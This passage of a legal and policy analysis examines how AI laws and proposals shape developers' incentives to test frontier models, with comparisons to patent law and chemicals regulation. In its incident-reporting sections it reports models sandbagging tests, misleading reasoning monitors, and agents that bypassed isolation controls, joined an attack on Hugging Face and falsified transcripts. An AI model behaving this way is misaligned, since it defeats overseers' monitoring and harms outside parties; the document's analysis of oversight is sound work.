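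Other judges were less receptive that year. The law firm JMBM (2019) reports that the court in *VLSI v. Intel* found Intel's ban on reading outside patents insufficient to show willful blindness. According to a later opinion from the District of Delaware, the patent owner then tried to add a claim that Intel employees had admitted the policy was meant to avoid triple damages. Kilpatrick Townsend's *Willful Blindness* describes another case, in which the court found no willful blindness even though the phone company Sprint had ignored emails offering it patents. Even a willfully blind company may not owe extra damages. Wolters Kluwer's *Willful Blindness and Enhanced Damages* points out that the doctrine replaces only the proof of knowledge. The patent owner still has to show that the conduct was egregious.

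The patent history partly supports critics of testing mandates. When knowledge of a patent triggered an expensive duty, lawyers advised companies not to acquire that knowledge, and they kept giving this advice after the duty ended. But few researchers reported being deterred. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because a technology company may face thousands of potentially relevant patents, while a frontier developer has a fairly short list of dangers to test for. It is therefore easier to require AI developers to look. Even for patents, *Enhancing Patent Damages* (Karshtedt 2018) proposes allowing extra damages against companies that recklessly fail to search, partly because the current rule discourages companies from reading patents.

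### Three developers

Suppose three developers each release a model that criminals use to shut down a city's water supply. People fall ill and sue. The first developer never tested its model's hacking ability, the second stopped testing after a worrying early result, and the third ran the full test through its lawyers.

The developer that never tested could well lose a negligence case, since its competitors run such tests and experts had warned of the risk. But the plaintiffs would struggle to show willful blindness unless they could prove that the developer already thought the model was probably dangerous, perhaps because the previous version had come close to the danger level. Punitive damages are possible if executives knew of a serious risk and refused to check, but that will be hard to prove if nobody wrote anything down.

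The developer that stopped early is in more trouble, though perhaps not for willful blindness. Suppose that one model in ten is dangerous, and that the early test flags 80% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones. After a bad result, the chance that the model is dangerous is

0.1 × 0.8 ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 31%

A model can therefore get a worrying test result and still be more likely safe than dangerous. If the test had flagged 95% of dangerous models and only 5% of safe ones, the probability of danger would be 68%, and a court might well call that high. The plaintiffs would then need evidence that the developer stopped testing to avoid the answer. An email telling the team to stop before it found anything worse would be enough. A jury might believe an email that gave a move to another project as the reason.

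Whatever the jury decided about willful blindness, the early test result would help to prove negligence because it shows that the developer had a specific warning. It could also support punitive damages. The developer would probably have done better in court if it had never started the test. This creates an unfortunate incentive, because a company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that it should either finish a dangerous test or not begin one, and not beginning costs less.

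The developer that tested through its lawyers knows the most and hopes nobody else can get at what it learned. Attorney-client privilege keeps confidential communications with lawyers out of court if their purpose was to get legal advice. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court applied the privilege to a company's internal investigation but said it protects communications, not the underlying facts. The plaintiffs in the water case could still question executives under oath about what they knew of the model's abilities. They could also ask for access to the model so their own experts could test it.

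Sending a report to a lawyer does not make it privileged. After a data breach in 2019, lawyers for the bank Capital One had the security firm Mandiant investigate. A federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to give Mandiant's report to the customers suing it. The bank argued that the report was protected because it was prepared for litigation, but the bank already had a contract with Mandiant for similar work, and the court decided that the bank would have wanted much the same report anyway. The bank had also shared the report with about fifty employees and four regulators. A developer that routinely tests every new model would likewise find it hard to argue that one set of tests was really for its lawyers.

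Since that ruling, law firms have commonly advised clients to have outside lawyers hire the investigators under a separate contract and to restrict who sees the report. Some also recommend using legal privilege to protect AI red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The law firm DLA Piper sells a service called legal red teaming. Lawyers can have a legitimate role in such work, since a company may need advice about whether the behavior testers found breaks the law.

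A testing mandate wouldn't necessarily end attorney-client privilege. In 2014 a federal appeals court applied the privilege to an internal investigation at the defence contractor KBR, although government rules required the company to have a compliance programme. The court held that legal advice only had to be one of the investigation's significant purposes. Other courts apply a stricter test. But if a law makes the developer hand its results to a regulator, most federal appeals courts would treat the privilege as lost in other lawsuits too, unless a statute preserves it.

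A developer also can't rely on a favourable test in its defence and keep the rest of its work on that subject secret. *Seagate* began as a dispute about how much confidentiality a company gives up when it uses its lawyer's opinion to show good faith. The developer in the water case would have to choose between proving that it had tested carefully and keeping its findings secret.

Privilege can also reduce what the company itself learns. A report is easier to keep privileged when fewer people see it, so the engineers who build the next model's safeguards may not see it.

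## What AI laws and bills make depend on a developer's findings

A statute can set the legal consequences of a developer's ignorance in advance, whereas courts decide them only after harm has happened. A duty to look for dangers applies whatever the developer already knows, while a duty triggered by a finding, such as a deadline for reporting an incident, applies only once the developer has learned something. Some laws and bills also require a developer that can't rule out a danger to add safeguards or hold the model back until it has good evidence that the danger is absent.

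In the worked example, most of the expected cost of a deep test came from the chance of having to pay for a $100 million fix. If a law requires the fix only after a finding, a developer can avoid it by not testing. If the law requires the fix from everyone who hasn't ruled out the danger, skipping the test costs $100 million, so a developer will test even if it never expects to pay damages. European chemicals law has such a rule, known as "no data, no market". But if a rule like this accepts an easy multiple-choice test as enough to rule out a danger, developers will run that test and skip the deep one.

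### What the state laws require

Three US states have laws on frontier developers: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Their main terms resemble one another, and the EU's AI Act differs from all three:

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
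| **Computing used in training** | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁵ |
| **Yearly revenue at which full duties apply** | Over $500m | Over $500m | Over $500m | No minimum |
| **Deadline for reporting an incident** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| **Maximum fine** | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | 3% of worldwide sales or €15m, whichever is higher |

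None of the three states requires a developer to run any particular test. *California Senate Bill 53* (AGORA, 2025) requires a large developer to publish and comply with a safety framework describing how it "approaches" ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the use of outside assessors. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is slightly more demanding because the developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same subjects.

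The law therefore requires a developer to do only the testing it has promised. A company can legally use just a questionnaire unless it promised more, such as weeks of expert elicitation. A developer can also weaken its framework without anyone's approval, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

When a large developer releases a model, it must publish a summary of the risk assessments it did under its framework, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. It may report that none did. For models used inside the company, it must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk, normally every three months. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, which also covers California, points out that a developer can limit what the state learns by assessing those risks less thoroughly.

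*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi, 2026), describes SB 53 as a way of generating evidence for later policy. The law lets companies design their own risk management and gives government bodies ways to check their claims. These checks can work well for false claims, but they work less well for tests that a company neither promised nor ran.

Illinois is the first state to require developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. Developers may redact parts of their public reports to protect trade secrets or security, but the auditor can see unredacted documents.

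But the audit covers compliance with the law, so the auditor mainly checks whether the developer did what its framework promised. That makes it harder for the developer to skip a promised test, but also gives it a reason to promise fewer tests. The developer has to publish a redacted copy of the audit report, so an auditor could still embarrass it by describing how little its framework promises.

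### What small fines do to the argument

Even the $3 million fine for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois is too small to deter the developer that saved $7 million by staying ignorant. It would deter the developer in the example where a mandate backfired, which saved only $2 million by not testing, if the state had more than a two-in-three chance of catching it. But neither fine would apply unless the developer's own framework had promised the deep test.

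Small fines also weaken the critics' case. Their example assumed a law that forced a developer to spend $100 million after a finding, and none of the three states has one. The nearest equivalent is a promise in the developer's framework to fix any danger it finds. If the developer found the danger and broke that promise, California could fine it up to $1 million. With a 10% chance of finding the danger, that adds at most $100,000 to the expected cost of testing, which is small compared with the $2 million cost of the test. The limit applies to each violation, so a developer that broke several promises could owe more. Under these laws, a finding would harm the developer more through publicity and its use as evidence in lawsuits than through fines.

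The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 was stricter than the final law. It barred large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. An amendment then replaced the whole article. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White) describes the final text as closer to California's law, though it kept New York's shorter reporting deadline. New York's new AI office can still add reporting requirements by regulation, and could use that power to make developers disclose how hard they tried to elicit dangerous behaviour.

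### What counts as an incident

SB 53's most important duty triggered by a finding is the duty to report a "critical safety incident". The statute lists four kinds:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
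- a model deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring.

The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The deception counts only if it demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk" and happens "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". New York and Illinois use the same four categories and the same exception.

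The list leaves out the results of dangerous-capability evaluations. A developer that finds its model could guide a novice through making a known virus has no incident to report, because nothing has happened yet. It has to summarise the result when it releases the model or, if it uses the model only internally, include the assessment in its confidential summaries to the state. Under these state laws, a finding of dangerous capability mostly leads to reporting requirements rather than the expensive duty that critics fear.

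The exception for evaluations is useful because it lets developers try to make a model deceptive without having to report each success. Researchers sometimes build a situation in which a model could gain by deceiving them, to see whether it will. OpenAI did something similar when it told GPT-6 Astra to underperform on a test and avoid detection. Without the exception, every success in such an experiment could be a reportable incident, and a company could report fewer incidents by running fewer experiments.

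### Surprises during a test

Suppose instead that Astra had deliberately failed a biology test without anyone telling it to, and had misled the monitor reading its reasoning. The testers designed that test to measure knowledge of biology. "This behavior" most naturally means deceiving the developer to get around its controls, so the exception wouldn't apply, and the developer would have to report the deception if it demonstrated enough added risk. But the statute doesn't define "designed to elicit", so a developer could argue that the exception covers anything a model does during a safety test.

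The natural reading has an odd result, which is that the same behaviour is reportable or not depending on what the testers had in mind:

| What happens | Must the developer report it under SB 53? |
|---|---|
| A model misleads its monitor in a test of whether it would do so | No |
| A model does the same in a biology test | Yes, if this demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |
| A model does the same during ordinary work at the company, and nobody reads the logs | Not until the company discovers it |
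| A model openly breaks out of a test and does $10 million of damage to another company's systems | No, if nobody is hurt |
| A spy copies the model's weights, and nobody is hurt | No |

Developers could respond by listing deception among the aims of every test. This would be useful if they then looked for it properly, but they might be able to claim the exception just by adding a sentence to the test plan. They could also read fewer logs. California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from "discovering" the incident, so a company that monitors its models closely will have more to report than one that doesn't.

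In New York, the 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer either determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough facts to reasonably believe so. Illinois also uses a reasonable-belief standard. This standard keeps a developer from delaying its report by ignoring the obvious conclusion from facts it already has, but it doesn't cover evidence in logs that nobody has opened.

The 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how hard the definition is to apply. According to the Institute for Law & AI, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents were involved, and 700 of them joined the attack. They bypassed the controls isolating them from the internet, and some falsified transcripts of their work. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation, which is designed to elicit hacking. But falsifying transcripts looks like deception aimed at the developer's monitoring, so there is a fair case that the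 exception didn't apply.

Even so, OpenAI might not have had to report the attack in California. Someone would have to judge whether the attack demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk, and the institute thinks developers can't judge that with confidence. The public record also doesn't confirm that training the internal model mainly responsible took more than 10²⁶ operations. If it took fewer, the model wasn't a frontier model under the law.

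The institute recommends requiring developers to report specified observable events even if no one is hurt, including a model bypassing its developer's controls, an autonomous cyberattack and the theft of unreleased weights. On its own, this would give developers less incentive to monitor, since monitoring would turn up more events they had to report. The institute therefore also recommends requiring developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, specifically to discourage willful blindness. It also proposes letting the state direct a developer to investigate particular questions after an incident.

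Its suggested catch-all is weaker because developers would have to report other incidents only if, in their own opinion, those incidents bear materially on public safety. A company that deliberately avoided forming such opinions would have little to report under it.

California may soon change its definition. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). In it, according to the institute, he asks state agencies to propose a wider definition that covers loss of control. In November, he announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight in a release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

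### The bill that California rejected

Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill in September 2024. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, usually called SB 1047, would have applied to models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train. Before using or releasing such a model, a developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable mass casualties or comparable harm. The developer would also have had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

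SB 1047 required developers to investigate their models and attached severe consequences to what they found. To counter the temptation to investigate less, the bill required courts to consider the quality and rigour of a developer's investigation when deciding whether it had taken reasonable care, so a company couldn't defend a release simply by showing that its tests had found nothing.

Its fines could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for the cheapest model the bill covered. But the state could collect them only if a violation had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, so shallow testing would usually have gone unpunished if neither followed. The bill would have influenced developers that worried about being sued after a disaster more than those that expected to avoid punishment.

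The early version of the exemption that Weil criticised depended on whether a developer could rule out dangers. A developer that did no testing would have had trouble qualifying. One that ran an easy test and found nothing had a better chance, so the rule mostly discouraged companies from skipping tests altogether.

*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that California was wise to turn from liability to transparency, citing the experience of insurers that cover cyberattacks. For years most companies had no duty to report attacks and kept them quiet for fear of lawsuits and bad publicity, so insurers lacked the data they needed to price the risk or recommend precautions. The lawyers that insurers supplied after an attack sometimes didn't want anyone to record which safeguards had been in place.

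This is good evidence that companies hide information that could be used against them in lawsuits, and a reporting duty helps counter that. But a company usually learns of a ransomware attack because the attackers demand money, while a developer gets no such notice when its model acquires a dangerous skill. The cybersecurity evidence is about hiding what a company already knows, so it applies only partly to testing.

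Parts of SB 1047 may return anyway. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reports that the September order revived the bill's "kill switch", a way to shut a model down. A kill switch would help contain a dangerous model, but it wouldn't give anyone a new reason to find out whether a model is dangerous.

### The European duty to evaluate

Among laws now in force, the EU's AI Act places the strongest duty on developers to examine their models. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming). The Act presumes such risk once training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

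The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, gives more detail on how thorough testing should be. It calls for results for a "fully elicited" model, as the Institute for Law & AI notes, and generally for independent evaluators as well as the developer's own staff. Signatories must decide whether each risk is acceptable, using a safety margin that allows for weaknesses in their assessments, such as poor elicitation. If a risk is not acceptable even with safeguards, they shouldn't go ahead with the model.

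A shallow test should count against a developer, because less certain results call for a larger safety margin. In practice, the developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and proposes its own margin, so the effect depends largely on whether the European Commission challenges them. The Commission has had the power to do so since August 2026, and it can also evaluate models itself.

The fines are large enough to affect whether a developer runs the deep test. If the developer that saved $7 million by staying ignorant had sales of $10 billion and faced the maximum fine, a 2.3% chance of getting caught would make the test worthwhile.

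Europe's reporting rules are less clear. Developers must report "serious incidents", but the Act's definition was written for AI systems with a specific purpose, such as software that helps run a power station. It covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. The Institute for Law & AI says "property" here seems to mean physical objects, so the definition on its own would probably leave out the attack on Hugging Face.

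The Commission's guidelines and the Code both add serious cybersecurity breaches. Neither is binding, although the Commission says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office. It didn't report an incident in May 2026 in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. The institute thinks uncertainty about the law may partly explain this.

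European rules have no exception for deliberate probing like the one in the state laws. The institute argues that an incident during an evaluation counts like any other, since the Act requires the evaluation. This could discourage risky tests, except that a European developer that stopped running them would break its duty to evaluate, and reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing under the Code. Companies have a stronger excuse for avoiding such tests on models they never mean to sell, because the Act mainly covers models on the EU market and lawyers disagree about how far it covers those used only inside a company.

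### OpenAI's and Anthropic's proposals

OpenAI and Anthropic both published plans for federal law in June 2026. OpenAI's plan would change developers' incentive to examine their models by reducing the negative consequences of a finding, while Anthropic's would do so by increasing the negative consequences of not looking.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require the most capable models to undergo an evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but couldn't block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded to them.

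A developer couldn't avoid this evaluation by choosing not to test its own model, and it would have less reason to fear the result. But it could still release a dangerous model. The developer that expected to pay for a tenth of the harm would find the $100 million fix cheaper only if publishing the finding more than doubled that share. That is possible, because victims could quote the government's warning in court.

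CAISI would also have a deadline. If CAISI missed it for lack of staff, hardware or capacity, or because of "other constraints", the developer could release the model without penalty. An underfunded agency would then allow models to be released unexamined. A developer might also gain by being slow to provide a version without safeguards, unless the time limit began only once the evaluators had everything they needed.

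OpenAI would limit incident reports to deployed models. The internal model that played the largest part in the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release. Under OpenAI's rule, a developer could conclude that it need not report a similar attack if only internal models carried it out. OpenAI would partly make up for this with periodic outside assessments that cover powerful models in internal use.

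Anthropic's (2026) framework, published the same month, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would have to test for four risks: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. They would also need an independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment.

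Under one of several enforcement options that Anthropic offers legislators, a government agency could act if an evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. It could also act if a required evaluation was missing, or if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or lacked the time or access to do a good job. The remedies would be the same in each case and include fines and a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem.

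This comes closest to removing the reward for ignorance. A developer that skipped the evaluation could face the same ban as one that failed it, and would have to run the evaluation to get the ban lifted. Fines would grow with worldwide revenue, so the largest companies couldn't treat them as a minor expense.

A developer could still hire a qualified evaluator who had enough time and didn't look very hard. Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases. One of its optional safeguards against government overreach would worsen the problem by preventing the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. Officials who suspected that an evaluator had missed something could do little if the required paperwork was complete.

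Anthropic also keeps the exception for deception in tests designed to elicit it, which leaves the same uncertainty about surprises. But it would require developers to report the theft of a model's weights even if no one was hurt.

### Independent evaluators elsewhere

The Massachusetts Senate's requirement for independent evaluators would go further than Illinois's audit if it survives negotiations with the House. Evaluators who examine the model can discover a danger that the developer didn't look for, while a compliance audit may only confirm that the developer followed a weak plan. The effect would depend on whether evaluators could choose their own tests and get a version of the model without safeguards.

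California took a smaller step in September 2026 with a law for certifying independent organisations to review AI models. The recitals to the State of California's executive order describe these organisations as expert enough to judge safety risks objectively and recommend remedies. Developers can use certification to identify reviewers they could hire, but this helps only if they want a serious review or another law requires one.

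In Congress, the draft Great American AI Act would require frameworks and release reports that closely resemble those in the state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It would also add audits by organisations that CAISI licenses, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The shorter deadline would only speed up reports of incidents that the developer already knows about.

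Federal review of models before release remains voluntary. OpenAI notes in its plan that developers already work with CAISI on such evaluations. The plan appeared a day after a White House executive order on advanced AI, according to Khan (2026) in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. A developer that takes part lets outsiders look for dangers it may have missed. A developer that expects bad results can decline, although officials and customers may wonder why.

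### Whether it pays to look less

The heaviest penalty that any developer has paid for a finding came from outside all of these texts. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Fable 5, it used export controls, which the Institute for Law & AI describes as an ad hoc response with no due process for the company. A developer deciding whether to test has to allow for that kind of response as well as for lawsuits, and neither appears in this table:

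| Law or proposal | Must the developer look? | What can a bad result trigger? | Is a developer that looks less better off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California SB 53** | Only as far as its own framework promises | A published summary, and whatever its framework promises | Slightly better off, unless it breaks its framework |
| **New York RAISE Act** | Same, but it must describe its methods in detail | Same | Slightly better off, though new regulations could change this |
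| **Illinois SB 315** | Same, with a yearly audit from 2028 | Same | Slightly better off if it promises little, worse off if it skips a promised test |
| **SB 1047 (vetoed)** | Yes | A ban on release if the risk is unreasonable | Worse off after a disaster, probably better off otherwise |
| **EU AI Act and Code** | Yes, using state-of-the-art methods | More safeguards, or no release | Worse off if the Commission checks |
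| **OpenAI's plan** | The government looks | Publication and recommended safeguards | No better off, unless the government misses its deadline |
| **Anthropic's framework** | Yes, with an independent evaluator | Fines or a ban on further releases | Worse off, unless it finds a lenient evaluator |
| **Massachusetts Senate bill** | Independent evaluators look | Depends on the final text | Probably no better off if evaluators choose the tests |
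| **Voluntary US review** | No | A request to delay or limit the release | Better off, apart from any damage to its reputation |

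## Evidence from chemicals: testing duties and missing toxicity data

Since 1976, US companies have had to tell the government when they learn that one of their chemicals poses a serious risk, but for decades they seldom had to find out whether it did. In *Commons Ignorance* (2004), Wagner, a law professor at the University of Texas, argues that this arrangement encouraged companies to stay ignorant, because American environmental laws mostly didn't require them to assess the harm they might be causing, and those that did so anyway could expect more regulation.

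### The Toxic Substances Control Act

The main US law on industrial chemicals is the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. Drugs, pesticides and food additives have their own laws. *To Test or Not to Test* (Creager, 2021) describes the first draft of the act, which White House environmental advisers wrote in 1970. It would have required companies to test new chemicals and show that they met health and environmental standards before selling them. The Commerce Department removed that requirement before the bill reached Congress. The Senate restored it in 1972, although the industry objected that animal tests could delay a product by three or four years and cost $200,000. The House left it out. Pressure for a law revived in 1975, when dozens of workers at a Virginia factory were found to have pesticide poisoning. The industry's trade association then helped negotiate a law without compulsory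 testing.

Under section 5 of the Act, a company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days before making a new chemical. It had to hand over any safety data it already had, but didn't have to produce new data. If the EPA did nothing within the 90 days, the company could go ahead.

Section 4 let EPA order tests, but only after issuing a formal rule. The agency generally had to show either that the chemical "may present an unreasonable risk" or that companies made it in large quantities and many people were exposed to it. EPA therefore often needed evidence of risk before it could require the tests that would provide such evidence. Lin (2010) reports in *Deciphering the Chemical Soup* that a rule could take two to ten years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. About 62,000 chemicals were already in use when EPA began this work, and by 2005 it had required tests on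 fewer than 200.

Section 8(e) required companies to report any information, including their own test results, that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a chemical presents a substantial risk. EPA could then use the information to order more tests or restrict the chemical.

EPA struggled to restrict chemicals because it had to prove that the risk was unreasonable after weighing the costs. In 1991 a federal appeals court threw out EPA's ban on most asbestos products, and over the next six years the agency didn't try to restrict any other chemical under the same section. After failing to justify the asbestos ban, EPA had little hope of restricting a chemical that nobody had studied.

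Wagner adds that a company gained little from a study that found no harm. Finding no cancer in rats doesn't rule out other diseases, or cancer in people. But finding cancer hurts the product, even if it's uncertain whether the result applies to humans. Most companies therefore had more to lose than to gain by testing, as in the economic models of compulsory disclosure.

Companies could use the lack of research as a defence. The EPA put a chemical called DMP on a list of substances whose releases companies had to disclose. The only two studies available on its safety came from the Soviet Union in the 1960s. In 1997 a federal appeals court rejected the listing because the studies were poorly documented, so companies that used DMP did not have to disclose its release.

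### What the public record contained

In 1984 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, estimated how much toxicity information existed for different kinds of substance. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, reproduces the results:

| Type of substance | Did US law generally require tests before sale? | Share with no toxicity information |
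|---|---|---|
| **Drugs and their other ingredients** | Yes | 25% |
| **Pesticides and their other ingredients** | Yes | 38% |
| **Food additives** | Yes | 46% |
| **Cosmetic ingredients** | No | 56% |
| **Other chemicals in commerce** | No | 76–82%, depending on production volume |

Substances that had to be tested before sale had more data, as supporters of mandates would expect. But the law can't explain the whole difference. Drug companies have to study how their products affect people anyway, to show that the products work. Cosmetic ingredients also had more data than industrial chemicals, even though they had no similar legal requirement. The gaps in data on drugs and pesticides were partly due to older products that reached the market before the testing rules.

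The council also found that companies had tested high-volume chemicals no more often than others. The tests they had done were usually the cheapest and quickest, which reveal the least about long-term harm. Of the 170 tests on industrial chemicals it examined, the council judged 57 inadequate and couldn't assess another 29.

Little had improved by the late 1990s. In 1997 the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, looked up a sample of 100 high-volume chemicals and found that 71% lacked a minimum set of screening data in the major databases. The industry's trade association did its own count and found too little data for 33 out of 100. In 1998 EPA reviewed about 3,000 chemicals that companies made or imported in amounts of over a million pounds a year. A full set of basic toxicity data was publicly available for only 7%, and nearly half had none.

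The most telling evidence concerns tests for whether a chemical causes mutations, a warning sign for cancer. Scientists developed quick versions in the 1970s, and the best known is the Ames test, which uses bacteria. Creager cites a report from the time that chemical companies already used it routinely on potential products, and commercial laboratories expanded because they expected the new law to increase demand. But in 1983 an analyst for Congress told the Senate that only 17% of notices for new chemicals included any data on mutations. The simplest test cost $1,000 to $2,000, and the analyst didn't think cost explained the missing data.

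A better explanation, suggested by a legal scholar in 1977, is that a positive Ames test might be enough for EPA to order more expensive tests. This supports the critics of AI testing mandates, because companies had found the test useful and could easily afford it. But the notices don't show whether companies stopped running the test or ran it and illegally withheld the results.

Drug companies, which had to satisfy a regulator before selling anything, used such tests almost universally and usually dropped products that failed. Creager cites a paper that found that 7% of marketed drugs and 20% of commercial chemicals caused mutations, and attributed the difference to early screening.

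### Studies that companies already had

In 1991 EPA invited companies to search their files for studies they should have reported under section 8(e). The Act allowed fines of up to $25,000 a day for each violation. Companies that joined the audit programme would instead pay $15,000 for each late study of effects on people and $6,000 for any other, up to a total of $1 million. They handed over 11,000 studies, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years, as Wagner notes.

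The number probably overstates how many serious dangers companies had concealed. Companies paid $6,000 per study up to a limit of $1 million, so after 167 studies a company could submit more for free and had reason to include doubtful cases. These companies had also done the research and failed to report it, which shows that they were hiding findings, whereas Wagner's larger argument is that companies avoid producing findings at all.

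A voluntary programme that began in 1998 also turned up old research. Chemical companies volunteered to provide basic data on most of the high-volume chemicals on EPA's list. By 2007, two years after the deadline for publishing the data, EPA had final submissions for only about half of those chemicals. Lin reports that companies seldom ran new tests and mostly sent in unpublished studies or estimated a chemical's toxicity by other means, such as comparing its structure with that of better-known chemicals. EPA doubted that the data would be good enough to assess risks, though they might help to decide which chemicals to study next.

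The companies therefore knew more than the public record suggested, so we can't use the missing data to measure how much they avoided learning. We also can't tell how much they would have tested without the Act. Thousands of the unstudied chemicals were on the market before 1976, so the Act can't have caused the original gap, though it did little to close it.

### Why lawsuits didn't fill the gap

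Courts say that manufacturers must test their products, so tort law could have made up for the weak statute. Wagner argues that tort law instead gave companies "immunity for ignorance". People who sue over a toxic chemical need scientific research showing that it can cause their disease. The manufacturer is best able to do this research, but if nobody has done it, the people suing usually have no case.

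Testing doesn't reliably protect a manufacturer either. Some states shield companies whose testing was as good as the science of the time allowed, but plaintiffs can often sue in a state that doesn't. A company whose testing falls slightly short of that standard can lose the protection, and its results can still be used against it.

Lin, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, adds that proving the cause of an illness became harder after 1993, when the Supreme Court told federal judges to examine the reliability of scientific testimony more closely. Some courts also want proof that exposure doubled the plaintiff's risk. Lin proposes treating the failure to test as a public nuisance, so that a court could order tests before anyone can show an injury.

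The long delay between exposure and illness also protects companies. *The Data Gap* (Cecot 2020) gives average delays of 18 years for asbestos and 25 for arsenic, by which time the company may have closed. One lawsuit did produce the missing research. In 2001, West Virginia residents sued DuPont for contaminating their water with C-8, a chemical it had used to make Teflon since the 1950s. No study of exposed people had linked C-8 to a particular disease. Most courts would have dismissed the case, but this one let the residents sue as a group, and DuPont agreed to fund a $20 million study, which linked C-8 to six diseases.

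DuPont also had information that it hadn't shared. In 2005 it agreed to a $16.5 million settlement with the EPA, which had accused the company of failing to report what it knew about C-8's risks.

Ignorance can also hurt a company that has done nothing wrong. Merrell Dow did little safety testing on Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, and lost some early lawsuits over birth defects. Later studies found that the drug caused birth defects extremely rarely, if at all. Better testing would have given the company a defence in those lawsuits.

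In *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, Wagner (2022) still thinks the incentives favour companies that control what scientists know about their products, and wants tort law to make these companies investigate what they have deliberately avoided learning.

### "No data, no market"

The European Union took the opposite approach in 2007 with a regulation called REACH. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a chemical a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and supply safety data. Without a registration, the company can't legally sell the chemical, a rule known as "no data, no market". Companies must supply more data at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year. REACH also covers chemicals already on sale, which companies had to register in stages by 2018.

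By that deadline, companies had registered more than 21,000 substances, and the agency had put much of the information online. Some of that information came from old studies, so the total doesn't measure how much new testing REACH caused. But companies could no longer keep a chemical on the European market by saying they had no data.

In 2018 Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment reported that about a third of the files it examined for the highest-volume chemicals failed to meet the requirements. In detailed checks that year, the European agency found important information missing from roughly 70% of files, although it had chosen files that looked likely to have gaps. At first the agency had to check only 5% of files in detail, but the EU later raised that share to 20%. A company with a deficient file could usually keep selling the chemical while the agency spent months or years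 asking for more information.

Companies often filled data gaps with read-across, which uses results from a similar chemical instead of testing the one they want to sell. Read-across can be good science and spares animals, but it lets the company choose the comparison, and the agency often found the evidence of similarity too weak.

The United States reformed its chemical law in 2016. EPA can now order tests without first issuing a formal rule, and it must reach a decision on every new chemical before a company may sell it. But Congress didn't require a basic set of tests for all new chemicals. Cecot found in 2020 that EPA generally still didn't require companies to provide toxicity data. In January 2021, EPA used its new power to order tests on nine chemicals.

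Companies do pay for research when it could free them from a restriction. For many substances that cause cancer, EPA assumed that no dose was safe unless someone showed otherwise. Wagner credits such protective rules with encouraging some private research, including industry-funded work suggesting that low doses of chloroform in drinking water were safe. In 2000 a federal court threw out EPA's target of zero for chloroform. The industry had a reason to investigate because the strict rule would stay in place without new evidence, but it also had a reason to want a particular answer. Wagner gives many examples of companies commissioning studies to discredit unwelcome findings.

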